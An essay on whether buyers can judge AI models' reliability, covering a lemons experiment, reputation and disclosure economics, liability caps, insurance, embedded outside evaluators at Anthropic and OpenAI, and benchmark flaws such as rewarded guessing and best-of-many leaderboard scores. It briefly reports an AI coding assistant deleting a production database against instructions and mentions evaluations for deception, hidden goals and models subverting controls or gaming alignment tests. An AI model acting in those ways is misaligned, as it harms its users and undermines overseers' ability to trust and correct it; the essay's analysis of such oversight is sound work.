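*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people behave when some of the AI systems on offer are low-quality. The study recruited 330 people online to make 30 yes-or-no decisions each, ten in each of three tasks: judging whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Each correct answer earned them about 10 cents.

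Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons about 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and participants weren't told how many. They learned after every decision whether the answer was right, but the ten systems changed each time, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score. Only lemons had low scores, but a third of the lemons had high ones. A final group of 30 people, for whom nine in ten systems were lemons, also saw a data-quality score that identified the good system.

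Based on earlier studies, Erlei and colleagues expected people to get about 55% of the answers right on their own, so delegating a decision made sense only when the chosen system was likely to do better. The table's delegation rates combine the groups with and without accuracy scores, which delegated about equally often.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance of a right answer, picking at random | Chance if avoiding low scores | Decisions handed to AI | Extra coins per ten decisions with scores |
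|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% | 36 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 24 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% | 8 (could be chance) |

People used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common. With three lemons, a typical participant would have done best to hand over every decision to AI, but people made 40% themselves. With nine, they still handed over a third, although this wasn't worthwhile even with the accuracy scores. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their guesses barely improved with practice.

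The accuracy scores helped people choose better systems. With three lemons, the extra 36 coins that people earned with scores amount to about 1.2 more right answers in every ten. Erlei and colleagues say that the scores almost entirely offset a doubling of the number of lemons, but their figures suggest that the scores made up for roughly two-thirds of the loss. Going from three lemons to six lowered the earnings of people without scores by 39 coins per ten decisions. People who had scores and faced six lemons still earned 14 fewer coins than people who had no scores and faced three.

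Full information helped most, adding 91 coins per ten decisions when nine of the systems were lemons. Yet participants who could see which system was good used it for only 57.7% of their decisions. This cost them an average of 147 coins over the experiment, equivalent to about five right answers. They may have overrated their own judgement or preferred to stay in control.

The experiment covers only the buyers' half of Akerlof's argument, because the simulated sellers couldn't change their quality, raise their prices or leave. When the number of lemons tripled, use of the systems fell only from 60% to 33%. If real buyers respond this weakly, bad sellers will keep many of their customers, and good sellers will gain less than they should from improving their systems.

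The lemons were also unusually bad. A system that gets 85% of yes-or-no questions wrong does far worse than a coin toss, so a few tries should raise suspicion. Buyers would find it much harder to tell a mediocre AI model that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time.

### Would expert buyers do better?

A bank choosing an AI model has more at stake than 10 cents and can spend weeks testing before it signs a contract. It can also keep using a system that works, which the experiment did not allow. But the participants saw the right answer immediately after every decision, which few companies can do.

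The evidence that expertise helps is mixed. Participants with higher AI literacy earned slightly more, but those who knew a task better were less willing to use AI for it. In two studies of medical specialists cited by Erlei and colleagues, endoscopists combined an AI system's advice sensibly with their own judgement, while radiologists did so only when the system's signal was certain. In both studies somebody had already verified the system's overall quality, which is what a buyer needs to find out.

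Companies can easily run some checks that consumers cannot. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published by the developer of the open-weight Kimi models, describes tests that show whether a host is running a model properly. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight AI chips each. The developer found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts', and found that incorrect settings, rather than cheaper models, caused many of the strange scores users had reported. It competes with these hosts, so it has a reason to publicise their faults. The tests only compare a host with the official version, so a buyer still has to find out how reliable the official version is.

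Expert buyers also have more influence than their numbers suggest, because labs respond to how much buyers spend. If the large customers who supply 74% of Anthropic's revenue all understood the evidence about reliability and nobody else did, λ weighted by spending would be about 0.74. In the worked example, a lab would then develop the reliable model for any F below about 0.18.

This is probably too generous, since a large customer isn't necessarily an expert one. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the person who buys an AI system for an organisation often neither uses it nor suffers from its mistakes. A purchasing manager might understand an audit and still choose the cheaper model, because another department will deal with the errors.

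A buyer's λ also varies with what is being judged. For hidden goals, it is close to zero even among experts. If λ is zero in the worked example, customers notice only that the better model is slower. A lab selling the better model would earn 0.38 before development costs, compared with 0.50 from the basic model.

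## Can reputation, disclosure or guarantees close the gap?

Safety work that customers can't see may not pay for itself, but a lab can win their trust by relying on its reputation, publishing evidence, promising to pay for failures or letting an auditor inspect its work.

### When honest work pays

Klein and Leffler argue that the prospect of losing repeat business can deter a seller from cutting quality that buyers can't see. Suppose a lab earns a profit of *m* on each job when it does all its safety work, and could save *g* per job by secretly skipping some of it. In each period, buyers have a chance *d* of finding out, and if they do, they all leave for good. The lab values a dollar of next period's profit at δ dollars today, where δ is below 1.

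Skipping the work for one period gains the lab *g*. If buyers find out, the lab loses its profit in every later period, which is worth

δm + δ²m + δ³m + … = δm/(1 − δ)

Honest work pays if *d* times this loss is at least as large as *g*. Rearranging gives

m ≥ g(1 − δ)/(δd)

A lab that plans to skip the work in every period until somebody notices faces the same condition.

Suppose the saving is $1 per job and δ is 0.9. If buyers are certain to find out, a margin of 11 cents is enough to keep the lab honest. If the chance that they find out is 5%, the margin has to be $2.22, and if the chance is 1%, it has to be $11.11.

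Competition would normally push such margins down. In Klein and Leffler's account, buyers know that a seller with no margin has no reason to stay honest, so they distrust a price that is too low. Sellers then compete by spending on things like brand advertising, which lose their value if customers leave. In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, Carl Shapiro (1983) explains the margin as a return on an investment. A new seller has to offer good quality at the price of poor quality until buyers learn how good the product is, and the later premium pays back the early losses. When buyers always learn the quality after one period, the premium in Shapiro's model is *g* times the interest rate, which is the formula above with *d* equal to 1.

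In AI, reputation should work well for quality that customers notice quickly. When infrastructure faults degraded some of Claude's answers in 2025, users complained within weeks. For a failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks, *d* is much lower. For hidden goals, *d* may be close to zero until something goes badly wrong. If so, no realistic margin is large enough for reputation to work.

The formula also assumes that every customer leaves. If only a fifth of them do, perhaps because the rest have built their software around the model, the margin has to be five times as large. A lab that expects to lose its customers to a rival's next model anyway will also care less about future profit, which lowers δ. With δ at 0.5 and a 5% chance of detection, the margin has to be $20 to outweigh a saving of $1, even if every customer leaves.

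Buyers can also punish a seller for being cautious. Nolan reports that Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could damage its reputation whatever the courts decide, and could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

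### Why silence should count as bad news

A lab with good test results can publish them. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) showed that this can force its rivals to publish theirs too.

Imagine five labs whose models get 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 75% of a buyer's tasks right. Each lab can prove its figure at no cost, and none can lie. If all five keep quiet, buyers assume the average, 85%, so the best lab gains by publishing. The other four average 82.5%, so the labs at 90% and 85% gain by publishing too. The remaining two average 77.5%, so the lab at 80% also publishes. Only the worst lab has nothing to gain, and buyers can infer its 75% from its silence.

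The argument breaks down if publishing is expensive. Suppose it costs a lab the equivalent of six percentage points of quality. The best lab still publishes, because it is left with 89 (95 − 6), and buyers would expect 85 if it stayed silent. The second lab also publishes, because it is left with 84, and buyers now expect 82.5 from a silent lab. The third would be left with 79, but buyers now expect 80 from a silent lab, so it stays silent, as do the two below it. For a real lab, the main harm from publishing may be that the information helps competitors or attackers. This also gives a bad lab an excuse, since buyers can't tell whether a silent lab is protecting trade secrets or hiding poor results.

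Buyers also have to draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had one player see a number from 1 to 5 and choose whether to reveal it to a second player, who then guessed it. The first player earned more for higher guesses. When the first player revealed nothing, the guesses were too high on average, so players with low numbers profited from withholding them. Customers reading a lab's safety documents have a harder task, because the game used simple numbers and known rules.

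The five labs in the example all reported the same measure, but real labs choose their own tests and can publish the ones that make them look good. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. If one lab reports its rate of harmful answers and another reports hours of security testing, a buyer can't tell which one has left out unfavourable results.

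The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies from 0 to 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, partly because the researchers had made the questions harder and added companies. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

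Companies can also answer a question without saying much. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes OpenAI's description of how it acquired data for two of its models. OpenAI's answer, that the data included public information and information from partners, users and human trainers, received no points.

If buyers treated a failure to disclose as a bad sign, companies with low scores would probably lose business and start disclosing more. The scores suggest that this pressure is weak, but they are an imperfect test because many of the questions concern training data and computing power, which a customer may reasonably not care about when choosing a model to answer its email. Disclosure laws could make companies report this information even if customers don't ask for it.

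### Promises to pay

A guarantee can let a buyer choose a safer model without understanding the safety evidence. The law firm, for example, is choosing between a model with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million leak and one with a 3% chance. A promise of full compensation would cost the safer model's lab an average of $100,000 a year and its rival $300,000. The safer lab can therefore offer the guarantee for $200,000 a year less, and the firm can choose by price. This works only if the firm can prove that the model caused the leak and the lab can afford to pay.

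AI vendors make promises of this kind about copyright. In September 2023 Microsoft said it would defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot products, and pay any damages, as long as the customers had used the built-in filters. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made similar commitments before the end of the year. Guarantees work unusually well for copyright because it is easy to prove that a customer has been sued, and the vendor controls both the training data and the filters. The promise also protects authors who are not party to the contract, because copyright law lets them sue the customer and the indemnity passes the cost to the company that can do most to prevent the copying.

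Vendors promise much less about wrong answers. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms offer the service "as is" and cap the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Someone who pays $20 a month and loses $50,000 by following bad tax advice could recover at most $240. Business contracts commonly set the cap at a year's fees, though a large customer may negotiate a higher one.

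Such a cap makes a guarantee much less informative about which lab is safer. If the law firm pays $100,000 a year and can recover no more than that, the promise costs the safer lab $1,000 a year on average and the other lab $3,000. The difference shrinks from $200,000 to $2,000, too little for the firm to notice in the price.

The reputation formula gives a similar result. If a lab has to pay L for each job when buyers discover that it skipped the work, honest work pays as long as

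d · (δm/(1 − δ) + L) ≥ g

With a margin of 11 cents, a 5% chance of detection and a δ of 0.9, the lab would have to owe $19 when caught for every $1 it saved, or skipping the work would still be profitable. If the customer paid $3 for the job and the contract caps compensation at that price, the lab saves $1 by skipping the work and loses 20 cents on average, so it comes out 80 cents ahead.

Liability caps are common in ordinary software contracts too, and for good reasons. A lab that charges 50 cents for a memo can't know whether the customer will file it or base a $50 million purchase on it. A customer who would be fully compensated for errors might also stop checking the answers. But because of the caps, customers learn little about a model's reliability from what the lab is willing to promise.

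Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises companies that buy AI to negotiate for notice of material changes to promised protections, a right to have problems fixed and, where feasible, a way out of the contract. Notice would be especially useful when a lab replaces a model and the customer has to start testing again. Small customers on standard terms can seldom get any of these rights.

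### What insurers will cover

A company that can't get a guarantee from the lab can try to buy insurance. Tomei and colleagues argue that this would also make AI safer, because insurers charge more for bigger risks. They cite some commercial property owners in the United States who faced higher premiums and installed new roofs to get a better rate. They also cite cyber insurers, which may raise the premium or refuse cover if a company's security is poor. An insurer sees claims from many customers, so it can learn about rare failures faster than any one customer can.

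Some insurers are moving to exclude AI risks from their policies, while others sell cover for them. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, released optional clauses, effective from January 2026, that exclude harm from generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion that applies to claims over almost any use of AI. Munich Re, by contrast, has sold cover for underperforming AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay for some losses when an AI system does worse than it did in an initial assessment. Such a policy could pay out if a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%. This rewards a company for choosing a steady model, provided that somebody measures its accuracy.

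Tomei and colleagues list several obstacles, including the difficulty of inspecting AI systems for weaknesses, unsettled liability law and the number of companies that depend on the same AI components. Shared models are a serious problem for an insurer. Suppose it covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year, and the total will rarely differ from that by more than $20 million. If all 10,000 companies use the same model and fail together, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. It must be able to raise that sum at any time, and it can't estimate the risk from a few years without losses.

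Insurance may not be available at any price for the worst outcomes. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, could cover. Tomei and colleagues suggest using catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens, to bring in more capital. These could help cover a large outage or a wave of cyberattacks, but their payout is limited, and a lab has no financial reason to prevent losses above that limit.

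### When the auditor needs the client

An audit directly raises the chance of detection. If it raises that chance from 5% to 50%, the margin needed to keep a lab honest falls from $2.22 to 22 cents per dollar saved. But an auditor who depends on the lab for work may prefer not to find problems.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) studied this conflict in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants must have a private auditor measure their pollution every year. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. For one common measure of airborne dust, the auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings lay just below the limit.

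The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. At about half of the plants, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated some of the measurements without warning, and in the second year more accurate auditors earned more. These auditors were 80% less likely than those at the other plants to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited also polluted less, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions.

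The plants received all the changes at once, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from the central fund and how much from the repeat measurements. The auditors also reported to a regulator that could close a plant, so plants had reason to fear honest reports.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the lab understand about the lab's systems. The six evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company can't veto their reports. It can require them to remove information in narrow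 categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model design, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator worried about being invited back could have left out that second judgment.

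The other report was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact anything not already public from this report, which is a wider right than the one it announced for the embedded team. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. A committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions. In a reply dated December 4, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), declined to give the committee the full report and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

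OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and announced assessments by four outside groups. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The interpretability company Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. The other two groups have published their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a search for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception.

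| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests |
| What the lab can keep out of the public report | Information in narrow categories | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
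| May the evaluator say that redactions affected its report? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row restores some of the force of Grossman and Milgrom's argument. Apollo Research, for example, can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Readers can then draw their own conclusions, but they will still struggle to tell whether OpenAI is hiding something embarrassing or protecting a commercial secret.

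Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to that. OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether they can see more than the agreed material. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version of Transluce's findings.

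These arrangements avoid the most obvious fault of the Gujarat system. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot beyond computing and workspace. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it takes no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies have given it free use of their models. But the labs still choose their evaluators, as the plants did, and no second team repeats the measurements. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. He adds that METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR acknowledges, and that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. He wrote this before the embedded team started work. METR's disagreement over the warning threshold is some evidence against his argument, though it came with the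 reassurance that the risk was low.

An honest auditor also needs a standard and a way to measure against it. Auditors in Gujarat had a legal limit for dust and an instrument to measure it. Cotra points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and that a good score on an alignment test may only mean that the model learned to pass it during training. Until that changes, evaluators can check whether a lab follows its own procedures and reasons sensibly from its evidence, but they can't certify that a model is safe.

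Customer demand also seems unlikely to have brought the evaluators in. In its announcement, Anthropic mentions its own public commitment in September and a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside evaluators. The reports so far concern automated research and catastrophic risk, while a bank comparing two models mostly wants to know how often each will get a loan application wrong.

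## Do benchmarks tell buyers how reliable a model is?

A bank that wants to compare two models can look up their benchmark scores for free. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, such as 500 programming problems, each marked as solved or unsolved. Labs publish scores with almost every new model, and journalists and investors repeat them. Most of these scores measure how much a model can do, but the bank mainly needs to know how often and how badly the model fails.

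### What labs report

When OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, Fortune (2025) covered its results on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. A research director at the investment firm ARK Invest said the agent had set a record on GAIA, a test of practical tasks for AI assistants. The attention was good publicity for OpenAI, but customers can't tell from either score how often the agent's reports will contain a false claim.

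The lab also chooses which tests to report. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists the results that developers had published for seven well-known models. They had published 36 of the 63 possible results on nine capability tests, and five of 63 on nine tests of safety, fairness and truthfulness. Three of those five were for one model, Claude Opus 4.5.

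Stanford HAI notes that labs run their own safety tests but rarely disclose the results on a common set of benchmarks, so the gaps don't prove that labs skip this work. Some of the nine tests are also several years old, and a lab may have replaced them with harder ones. Either way, a buyer can compare the seven models on mathematics and programming but hardly at all on safety.

Safety scores can mislead even when labs publish them. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks across dozens of models and found that many correlated highly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A lab could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. The finding also helps the case for the market, because if some kinds of safety improve whenever models become more capable, buyers who pay for capability get them at no extra cost. But a safety score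 that rises with capability adds little to what capability scores already show, so buyers most need separate measures of the qualities that don't improve with capability.

### What an average hides

Two agents with the same benchmark score can differ in how reliable they are for a buyer. For example, a company might have ten tasks to do every day and a choice between two agents that each succeed 90% of the time. One agent always fails at the same task and never at the other nine, so the company can give that task to a person and rely on the agent for the rest. The other agent has a 10% chance of failing at any task on any day. Its chance of getting through a five-day week without failing at a given task is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so on average about four of the ten tasks will go wrong at least once that week, and the company can't know in advance which ones.

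An average also counts all failures equally, so a serious failure might lower a benchmark score by only one point. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy doesn't distinguish a formatting error from a deleted file. It mentions Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

Most benchmarks are too small to reveal rare failures. By the rule of three, a model with a perfect score on 500 questions could still fail on up to 0.6% of tasks.

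The answer keys contain mistakes too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which found wrong or physically impossible reference answers for 16 of them. A model that answered all 99 correctly would score about 84%. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service simulation, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. When they compared the two sets, models looked better calibrated on the clean one, because a faulty key makes a model look overconfident when it is confident and right.

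### Why guessing pays

Models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace part of the problem to how benchmarks award points. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with even a 1% chance of guessing right therefore scores higher, on average, by guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with invented details.

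Their remedy is to subtract points for mistakes. Let *q* be the model's chance of being right, and let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t and simplifying leaves q − t. Answering therefore scores better than "I don't know", which earns zero points, only when q is greater than t. If a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident, the penalty has to be 0.75/0.25, or three points.

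Suppose two models take a test with 100 questions. Each can answer 60 correctly without guessing, and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One model answers "I don't know" to those 40. The other guesses, and on average gets 70 right and 30 wrong.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Score of the model that guesses | Score of the model that admits ignorance |
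|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 75% | −20 | 60 |
| 9 | 90% | −200 | 60 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model that guesses scores ten points higher, and a lab that trains or selects its models by such scores will end up with models that guess more.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the buyer. If a correct answer to a tax question saves a firm $100 and a wrong one costs it $900, the firm wants a model that answers only when it is at least 90% sure. A programmer who runs automatic tests on every piece of code loses little when a guess fails, so ordinary scoring suits that work fairly well. Kalai and colleagues therefore suggest stating the penalty in the instructions for each question, which would also show whether a model becomes more cautious when the penalty rises. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*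 (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, is a later version of the argument.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes changing how the benchmarks that labs already advertise are scored, rather than adding more tests for hallucination. A model that answers "I don't know" may do well on a specialised test whose results few people read, and still drop down the main rankings.

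### Publishing the best of many tries

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena, scores models using visitors' votes, with no answer key. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their comparisons, and one 11 points ahead about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied records of two million of these comparisons and found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model at once, without having to publish the scores of the versions they dropped. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

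Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues showed this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would, by luck, score about 20 points too high on average.

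LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference between the two scores was well within the margin of error. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit several versions. Singh and colleagues had also simulated the effect of private testing and reported gains of 50 to 100 points. LMArena objected that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes came in.

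LMArena is probably right that the error from a lucky early score shrinks as new votes come in. In the example with 27 copies, the error would fall from 20 points to 10 once the chosen copy had received as many new votes as it started with. But by then the launch would be over, and buyers may have already read the early ranking. LMArena promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

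Real versions differ, so a company that picks the top scorer also picks the version that best suits Arena's voters. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. The software developer Simon Willison thought an earlier LMArena statement missed the main point, that companies have a reason to game the ranking if they can hide their lower scores.

The qualities voters like may also differ from those that make a model reliable. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its results on other tasks improved little. LMArena replied that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the result is weak evidence of how people would vote. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard,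 so both sides have an interest in the outcome.

Meta's Llama 4 release showed how much an advertised model can differ from the one released. Meta announced an Arena score that put an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model in second place. It released a different version to the public, which came 32nd when LMArena tested it. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results had been "fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving on bad terms, but the evidence for the gap between the two rankings doesn't depend on his account. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* notes that Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle had earlier blamed differences between cloud services when people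 had trouble reproducing the company's results.

Outsiders spotted the problem within days because anyone could download and test the public version. The affair embarrassed Meta and contributed to a reorganisation of its AI work. Exaggerated scores can therefore damage a company's reputation when they are easy to check. A lab that only trained its model to suit the test would be much harder to catch.

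### Right once, or right every time

Google researchers have built a benchmark that measures consistency directly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that requires all four answers in a family to be right.

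Most of that drop comes from multiplying probabilities. A model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent answers right 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, of the time. The same calculation applies when a buyer automates a process with four such steps, but a launch announcement usually gives only the 97%. The stricter measure also separates models that look similar on easier ones. Kelly and colleagues highlight 12 models that almost always got at least one answer right in four tries, but their scores for getting all four right ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

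Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score. Rojas (2026) points out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that no Google model came first on Google's own test. That makes it less likely that the researchers designed the exam to favor Google's models.

Kelly and colleagues left out any original question that all five models they tested it on answered correctly in all four tries, so these percentages are not everyday failure rates. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, so a law firm that uses a model only to read contracts should see fewer errors than a warehouse that uses one to count boxes in photographs.

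Agents that carry out longer tasks have a similar problem. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and τ-bench. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions and deliberately made some of the agents' tools fail. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but their overall measure of reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

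Part of this result depends on how they define consistency. If a model succeeds at a task in a fraction *p* of its runs, it scores

(2p − 1)²

A model scores 1 for consistency on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, but only 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five. If an older model always failed a task and its successor succeeds in four runs out of five, consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.36, although most customers would prefer the successor. Rabanser and colleagues chose this definition to keep reliability separate from accuracy, so their flat trend doesn't show that newer models cause their users more trouble.

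The study also found that many models did worse when someone merely reworded the instructions, even though they coped well with broken tools. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The three companies' best models had similar reliability scores, so customers can't gain much consistency by switching supplier. This could be because consistency is technically difficult, or because no lab expects to earn much from it. The results don't show which explanation is right, and they come from only two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each.

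### Do models improve once somebody measures the problem?

Independent organisations now publish some of the scores that labs leave out. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for declining to answer, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer.

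In the AI Index, these rates range from 22% to 94% across 26 models. The small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 26%, while the larger Claude Opus 4.6 had 61%. A buyer who chose the more capable of these two models would have got the one that was less honest about its limits.

Google's models are the clearest example of improvement after such a test appeared. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, the same month as AA-Omniscience, and had a hallucination rate of 88%. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came out three months later with a rate of 50%. Google may have been working on the problem already, so the timing doesn't prove that the test caused the change.

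OpenAI's models improved much less. OpenAI wrote in *Why language models hallucinate* that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. Yet GPT-5.4, released about six months after the company's researchers had explained why models guess, had a hallucination rate of 89%. The website Live in the Future reported that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had the highest accuracy recorded on the test up to then, 57%, and a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. Out of 100 questions, it would therefore get 57 right and about 38 wrong, and decline about five, for a net score of about 19. A model that got only 45 right and declined the rest would have a net score of 45, but it would rank lower on accuracy. OpenAI understood the problem and had a public measure of it, but apparently neither was enough to change how these two models behaved.

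A hallucination rate also means little unless the buyer knows how the test works. The software company Vectara measures how often models add false information when they summarise a document. An experimental version of DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, had a rate of 5.3% on that test, while DeepSeek V3.2 had a rate of 82% on AA-Omniscience. Vectara's test gives the model the facts and calculates the rate across all summaries, whereas AA-Omniscience makes the model rely on memory and calculates the rate only across the questions it fails to answer correctly. Vectara's figure is more useful to a company that wants to summarise its own files, and the AA-Omniscience figure to one that wants answers without supplying documents.

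Rabanser and colleagues found clear progress on two other qualities. Recent models violated τ-bench's rules much less often. These violations include changing a booking without permission, but the most common were still wrong charges and refunds. Recent models were also better calibrated, so when they claimed to be 80% sure, they were right closer to 80% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues think labs may have trained specifically for these qualities, since consistency hardly improved over the same period.

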